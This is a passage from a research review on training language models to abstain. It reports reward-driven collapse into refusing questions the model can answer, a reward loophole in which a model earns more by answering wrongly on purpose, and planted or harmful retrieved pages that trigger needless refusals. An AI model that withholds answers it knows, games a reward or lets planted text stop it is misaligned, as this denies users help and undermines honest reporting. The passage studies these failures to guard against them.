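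The proof covers simplified models, so Che and colleagues also trained real ones. They mixed questions from TriviaQA and PopQA so that answering every question would lose points. Each response had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could directly read the probability that a model would answer. They did not divide rewards by the standard deviation, so that step cannot explain the result.

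They tracked 500 held-out questions that Qwen2.5 1.5B usually got right. In all three runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.0 to under 0.01 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the questions that the model usually got wrong and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.0, which confirms that the reward signal from hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of one collapsed run, the reward signal was exactly zero and the pull towards the original model was below 0.0000000002. In the matching control, the reward signal was 108.

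In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, the probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near zero for roughly 6,000 more, but then recovered. By the end, the median was back at 1.0, though the mean was only 0.65. Few developers would keep training for thousands of steps in the hope of such a recovery. Both models come from the same family, and Che and colleagues did not test refusals that can appear anywhere in a response.

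### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL reduced errors without runaway refusal, which can still be consistent with the theory. At L = 1, answering everything loses points only if average accuracy is below 50%, and Che and colleagues suggest that training with retrieved documents may keep accuracy above that. The published results are consistent with this explanation. With documents, the untrained Llama got 48.8% of the CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong, so it was right on 53% of the questions it attempted. On Natural Questions without documents, where Gao and colleagues saw severe over-abstention, Llama was right on 41% of its attempts and Qwen on 34%.

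The fit isn't perfect, because without documents, Llama was right on only 47% of its attempts on CRAG, yet the trained version still answered more than half of the questions. These are also test results, and nobody has published accuracy on the training questions, which is what matters. A rising reward isn't conclusive either, because the reward also rises during a collapse.

### Training a confidence report instead

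Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and also report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward combines a bonus for being right with the Brier score:

reward = α × y + 1 − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer applies a threshold to c only when the system is in use. Because the model always answers, its probability of answering cannot fall to zero, which would remove both signals.

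The weight α has to be greater than 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time on a question and honestly reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, but one that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports a confidence of 0 earns 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate mistake still earns 1.

In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and α = 2, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run. Damani and colleagues had already combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score in 2025. Che and colleagues add a proof of why the correctness bonus needs the larger weight.

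The main limitation is that Che and colleagues tested only confidence read from the model's internal state by a small added component, not confidence that the model writes out. The training questions would also have to include conflicting documents, since contradictory passages can make a model less accurate without lowering its confidence.

Another option is to state a threshold in the prompt and reward the model for following it, but the evidence that this helps is weak. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), making the reward depend on the requested threshold raised the average score on TriviaQA by 0.036, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084.

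### Rewards that adjust to the question

KARL keeps abstention in training but varies its reward by question. If at least one response in a question's group is correct, the program treats the question as answerable and gives both errors and abstentions −1. If none is correct, an abstention gets 1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this variable reward and the other half use a binary reward, under which a group containing only errors and abstentions provides no training signal. In the second stage, every question uses the variable reward.

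Both stages are needed. Without the second stage, Llama got 50.6% of Natural Questions right and 31.4% wrong. Adding it reduced wrong answers by 14.7 points and right answers by 7.9 points, which is a net gain if L is above 0.54. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it produced no abstentions for the second stage to reward.

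KARL treats a question as answerable if at least one response in the group is right, and it then penalizes abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer. If a model is right half of the time on a question, a group of eight responses contains at least one right answer 99.6% of the time. This could be harmful when documents conflict. A model that picks one of two dates at random would almost always produce the right one somewhere in the group, so KARL would train it to keep guessing.

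*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, the share of attempts in a group that are right. It adds 1 minus twice that share to the advantage of each abstention, so an abstention gains 0.5 when a quarter of the attempts are right and loses 0.5 when three quarters are. In one training run with Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR beat the plain ternary reward on only 17 of AbstentionBench's 31 datasets. It also adds the most to abstentions in groups where every attempt fails, the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap.

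Before training a search agent, Zhang and colleagues' method, AWA-RL, estimates how often the agent can answer each question. It gives a larger reward for abstaining on harder questions. A "courage" setting lowers that reward for every question. At the setting that worked best, the reward for abstaining on a question with a 30% success rate is 0.21 instead of 0.70. If the agent abstains more often in a batch than expected, the reward falls further and can become negative. The table compares AWA-RL with fixed rewards, both for an untrained agent and for one first trained on 5,000 worked examples of searching.

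| Reward for abstaining | Untrained start: right | Untrained start: declined | After examples: right | After examples: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 for every question | 0.0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| Adjusted by AWA-RL | 45.9% | 24.6% | 52.9% | 19.2% |

The worked examples alone prevented the collapse, probably because the agent then found enough correct answers to learn from. AWA-RL prevented the collapse with or without the examples, and when used after them it raised RA-F1 from 55.6 to 58.5.

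This caution may not carry over to other conditions. In a later test, Yang and colleagues gave the published AWA-RL agent questions whose evidence they had deleted. On one of their two test sets, the agent never explicitly declined to answer. It guessed wrongly on 27% of the questions in that set, and on 60% it requested a fifth search when the test allowed only four, so the search limit accounts for part of the failure.

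### Training on documents that contradict each other

In EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues tested a reward mainly on conflict between documents, which the work on TruthRL, KARL, TIAR, AWA-RL and confidence reports did not do. They trained search agents on Wikipedia questions for which one original passage states the answer, and added up to eight paraphrased pages making the same false claim. In other versions of the corpus, the added pages were true or the passage with the answer was missing. The reward was 1 for a right answer backed by the original passage, 0.25 for a right answer without that backing and −0.1 for an error. Abstaining earned 1 if the evidence was missing and 0 otherwise.

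Training with the error penalty alone did not help the model handle conflicting pages. With eight false pages present, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B switched to the false claim on 58.8% of the questions it had answered correctly without them, and after this training it switched on 69.4%. The full method reduced this to 28.9%, mainly because it first showed the model examples of searching past the repeated pages to find the original. The model still answered only 16.7% of all questions correctly with eight false pages present.

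Its abstentions were also poorly targeted. The trained Qwen declined 37.6% of the questions whose evidence was missing and 27.8% of those whose evidence was intact. The gap was wider for Llama 3.1 8B, at 52.5% against 25.0%. Because the original passage is always right in this test, abstaining is never the correct response to a disagreement. EchoSpec therefore shows how a reader can learn to find the better source, but not how to recognise disputes that the sources can't resolve.

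### Refusals that someone else can trigger

If a reader model declines to answer whenever its sources disagree, anyone who can get a contradictory page into the search results might stop it from answering, even if nobody believes the page.

Harmful text in retrieved documents has a similar effect. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, mixed harmful passages into the documents for harmless questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in their test set, and Qwen1.5 7B refused 4.7%. Dangerous content, rather than disagreement between documents, caused these refusals, so they show only that retrieved text can cause needless refusals and that models differ greatly in how susceptible they are.

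A test for planted contradictions would start with questions that the reader answers correctly from documents that agree. The evaluator would add one contradictory page from a plainly unreliable source, since a credible contradiction may justify abstaining. In a separate run, the evaluator would instead add an irrelevant page of the same length. If abstention rises much more with the contradictory page than with the irrelevant one, an unreliable source is enough to stop the reader from answering.

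### Checks that expose excessive refusal

An evaluator can first apply the same scoring to a program that always abstains. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, TruthRL reports a score equal to the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Its Llama scored −0.9 with documents and −7.7 without them. Both were large improvements over the untrained model, but a program that always abstains would have scored 0. On LIT-RAGBench, that program would be correct on 60 of the 114 questions, but it would score only 20% on the published average because that average weights five categories equally. A second program should abstain at random as often as the tested reader does. Comparing the two helps identify scores like Rely, on which random refusals still raise the score even though a program that always abstains does badly.

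Reports should give coverage on answerable questions alongside every abstention score, as the false abstentions in GRAB-RAG showed. Yang and colleagues' test of MADAM-RAG, the debate method described earlier, is another example. With one false page, MADAM-RAG switched to the false claim on 7.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 41.9% for the same model without the method. But MADAM-RAG declined 76% of the questions even when there were no false pages.

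Forcing a model to guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did, shows whether it could have answered the questions it refused. In Che and colleagues' experiment, the forced guesses were 94 to 97% accurate, so the model was withholding answers it knew. Using another model's answers instead takes less work. A version of Llama trained only for accuracy was right on 19.6% of the standard questions that the EchoSpec version declined, so most of those refusals were probably reasonable. Forced answers are harder to interpret when documents conflict, because a model that picks between two dates at random will be right about half of the time without knowing which source to trust.

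Finally, the test set needs some questions whose documents agree and some whose documents disagree but where one source is clearly better. A reader that has learned to judge conflicts will answer both kinds and abstain mainly when the evidence is evenly balanced. Developers can run a small set of these questions throughout training and plot coverage for each kind alongside the average reward. In Che and colleagues' runs, this plot would have shown the collapse within ten steps.
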